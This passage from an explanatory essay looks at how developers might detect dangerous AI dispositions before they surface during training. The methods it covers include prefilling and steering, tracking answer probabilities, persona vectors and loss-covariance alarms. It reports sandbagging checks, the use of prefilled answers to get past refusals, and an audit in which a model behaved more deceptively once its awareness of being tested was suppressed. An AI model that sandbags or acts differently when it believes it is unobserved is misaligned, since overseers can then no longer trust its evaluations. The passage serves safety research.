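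A short period of fine-tuning can push a model past the crossover. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, which let them use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Their predictions were about abilities, and the same approach may not work for an unwanted disposition.

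Prefilling takes less work. The tester writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. If the gap is strongly negative at the first word, where the model would normally refuse, but positive at every later word, a prefilled answer reveals behaviour that ordinary sampling almost never reaches. Steering, which Nadaf used with persona directions, can also push the model towards this behaviour.

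The main problem with all three is that a strong enough intervention can create the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Nadaf's steering, for example, produced misaligned answers from a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning. Such a result shows that the model can produce the behaviour, but gives little evidence about whether normal training was moving towards it.

Jones and colleagues raise a related objection to bringing out a behaviour by searching for prompts or fine-tuning the model. The search can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. A fair comparison would apply the same search or fine-tuning to an earlier checkpoint, or to a similar model without the suspected disposition. The difference between the two results is more informative than either result alone, though a later checkpoint may also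 learn faster in general, which would make every behaviour easier to bring out.

### Which outputs to score

The case for using answer probabilities as an early warning rests partly on BIG-Bench. On several of its tasks, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the right answer had already been rising smoothly in smaller models. Some alignment researchers concluded that developers could watch for power-seeking or deception in the same way, by tracking the likelihood of such answers before any model gives them.

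Critics of the proposal objected in online discussions that a smooth curve does not show where the jump will come. Its supporters conceded that they expected to predict only whether a behaviour would emerge, not when. Sceptics also pointed out that nobody had checked the tasks on which accuracy stayed flat. If log-likelihood rises smoothly on those tasks too, a rising curve is only weak evidence that a jump is coming.

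A coherent deceptive answer can become more likely simply because larger models are better at producing coherent text of every kind. In one example from Jason Wei and colleagues' work on emergent abilities, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together until training computation reached a little over $10^{22}$ operations, and only then diverged. Someone who tracked only the wrong answers up to that point would have predicted more errors. It is better to track the difference between the competing answers' log-probabilities, although this can also stay constant while the mechanisms behind both answers grow.

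It is also unclear how to measure a tendency to conceal abilities or to break into other computers, because neither has an obvious equivalent to the one right answer of an arithmetic problem. A low likelihood may reflect a poor choice of prompt. With the standard prompt, a large language model stayed at 50% on one BIG-Bench task, the score expected from guessing, but it approached 100% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

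Defenders of early warning accept much of this but are more hopeful. They expect that when a capability surprises people, it will usually be because nobody measured the right thing. They also note that experiments could test this. A researcher could show a forecaster only the small models' probabilities on a task, ask for a prediction about the large ones, and count how often the prediction is right. Hu and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind, with mixed results.

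The calculations about sampling and log-probabilities hold for any two answers whose scores add up in the way the model assumes, but applying them to dispositions requires guesses that no experiment has yet confirmed. A tendency to seek power, for example, might depend on many separate mechanisms rather than on one circuit that grows steadily against one competitor. Different prompts would then probably flip at different times, and a broad behavioural test would give more warning than the simple model suggests. Some participants in the debate expect deception to develop gradually for this reason. If the tendency instead depended on a circuit that forms all at once, the probabilities might show no trend beforehand. The mathematics shows that a long hidden build-up is possible, but not how often dangerous dispositions develop that way.

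### Looking inside without knowing the mechanism

Researchers derive internal progress measures such as restricted loss from the finished mechanism, so these measures replace the problem of choosing which outputs to test with the problem of choosing what to measure inside the model. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective.

This matters most in the case that worries safety researchers, a disposition nobody has seen before. Nobody has analysed its finished mechanism, so there is no ready-made measure of its progress. Barez and colleagues describe one area where researchers do make predictions in advance, which is whether a model will memorise a particular piece of training text, but there they know the target from the start.

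Persona vectors need less prior knowledge. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or malice. Researchers can extract it automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The method does not require a finished mechanism, but someone still has to think of the trait. Barez and colleagues report that movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the model's personality. However, good correlation does not guarantee advance notice, since Nghiem and colleagues found that their monitor's median lead over behaviour was zero.

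*early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post explaining a preprint on phase transitions, proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the mechanism or naming the trait. The method tracks the loss on each of a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps and checks whether the losses fluctuate together. Because a new capability affects many examples at once, their losses should start to move together as training begins to explore the relevant direction, perhaps before any of them falls noticeably.

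The method summarises these fluctuations in a covariance matrix and calculates the variance of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the examples' losses move together in one pattern. If the losses of four examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues are 1 and their variance is 0. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues become 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their variance rises to 0.75. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the losses. For the same reason, it is a test of outputs, applied repeatedly during training.

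The post explains why even a perfect version of this method would miss some changes. Before a continuous transition, the valley that holds the system in its present state flattens, so disturbances take longer to die away and fluctuations grow. Observers can use both effects as warnings. In a first-order transition, the system can jump to a separate valley without the present one flattening first, so there may be no warning. The post makes a partial exception for cases where a small region of the new state forms first, because an observer might detect it before it spreads. Researchers have not settled which kind of transition grokking is, so they cannot yet say how much warning to expect.

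Even if such an alarm worked, the correlated losses would indicate only that the model was learning something new that affected several of the chosen examples. They would not show whether the model was gaining a better grasp of grammar or a harmful disposition, and a disposition that affected none of the examples would produce no alarm.

### What developers do in 2026

Developers already test models before training is finished. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that it evaluated several snapshots from throughout training to see how dangerous capabilities developed. Some were "helpful-only" versions, not trained to refuse harmful requests. Leaving out refusal training removes a competitor, in the terms used here, because that training makes harmful answers less likely. A helpful-only version can therefore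 reveal a capability that the final model's ordinary answers would mask.

Testing snapshots of the model during training gives advance warning of the crossover only if each test records something that changes before the top answer does, such as probabilities, rare samples or the response to a standard push. If ten tests record only top answers, they will all give the same result as long as the gap is negative each time.

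Detecting a rare behaviour still depends on the number of samples. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage describing how Anthropic checked its dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a pool that included transcripts from two partially trained snapshots. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of transcripts, but will probably miss one that occurs in 0.01%.

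OpenAI ran a larger simulation for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, its rate would probably be below one in 18,000. With one relevant choice per task, that would correspond to a logit gap below about −9.8. Tasks for coding agents usually involve many choices, which makes the test more sensitive. With 100 equally risky choices in each task, the same result would lower the limit per choice to about −14.4. Both figures apply only to situations that resemble the simulated tasks.

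Some tests use the pushes described above. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports minor regressions in the model's resistance to prefilled answers and harmful system prompts, even though it improved on its predecessor in most measures of alignment. A narrowing gap might produce this pattern, but something specific to prefilled text could equally explain it.

Audits now also use model internals. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers white-box analyses, which examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Anthropic did similar analyses of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the model behaved more deceptively. Ordinary tests would have missed that difference, but the auditors found it because they had already decided to look for awareness of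 being tested.
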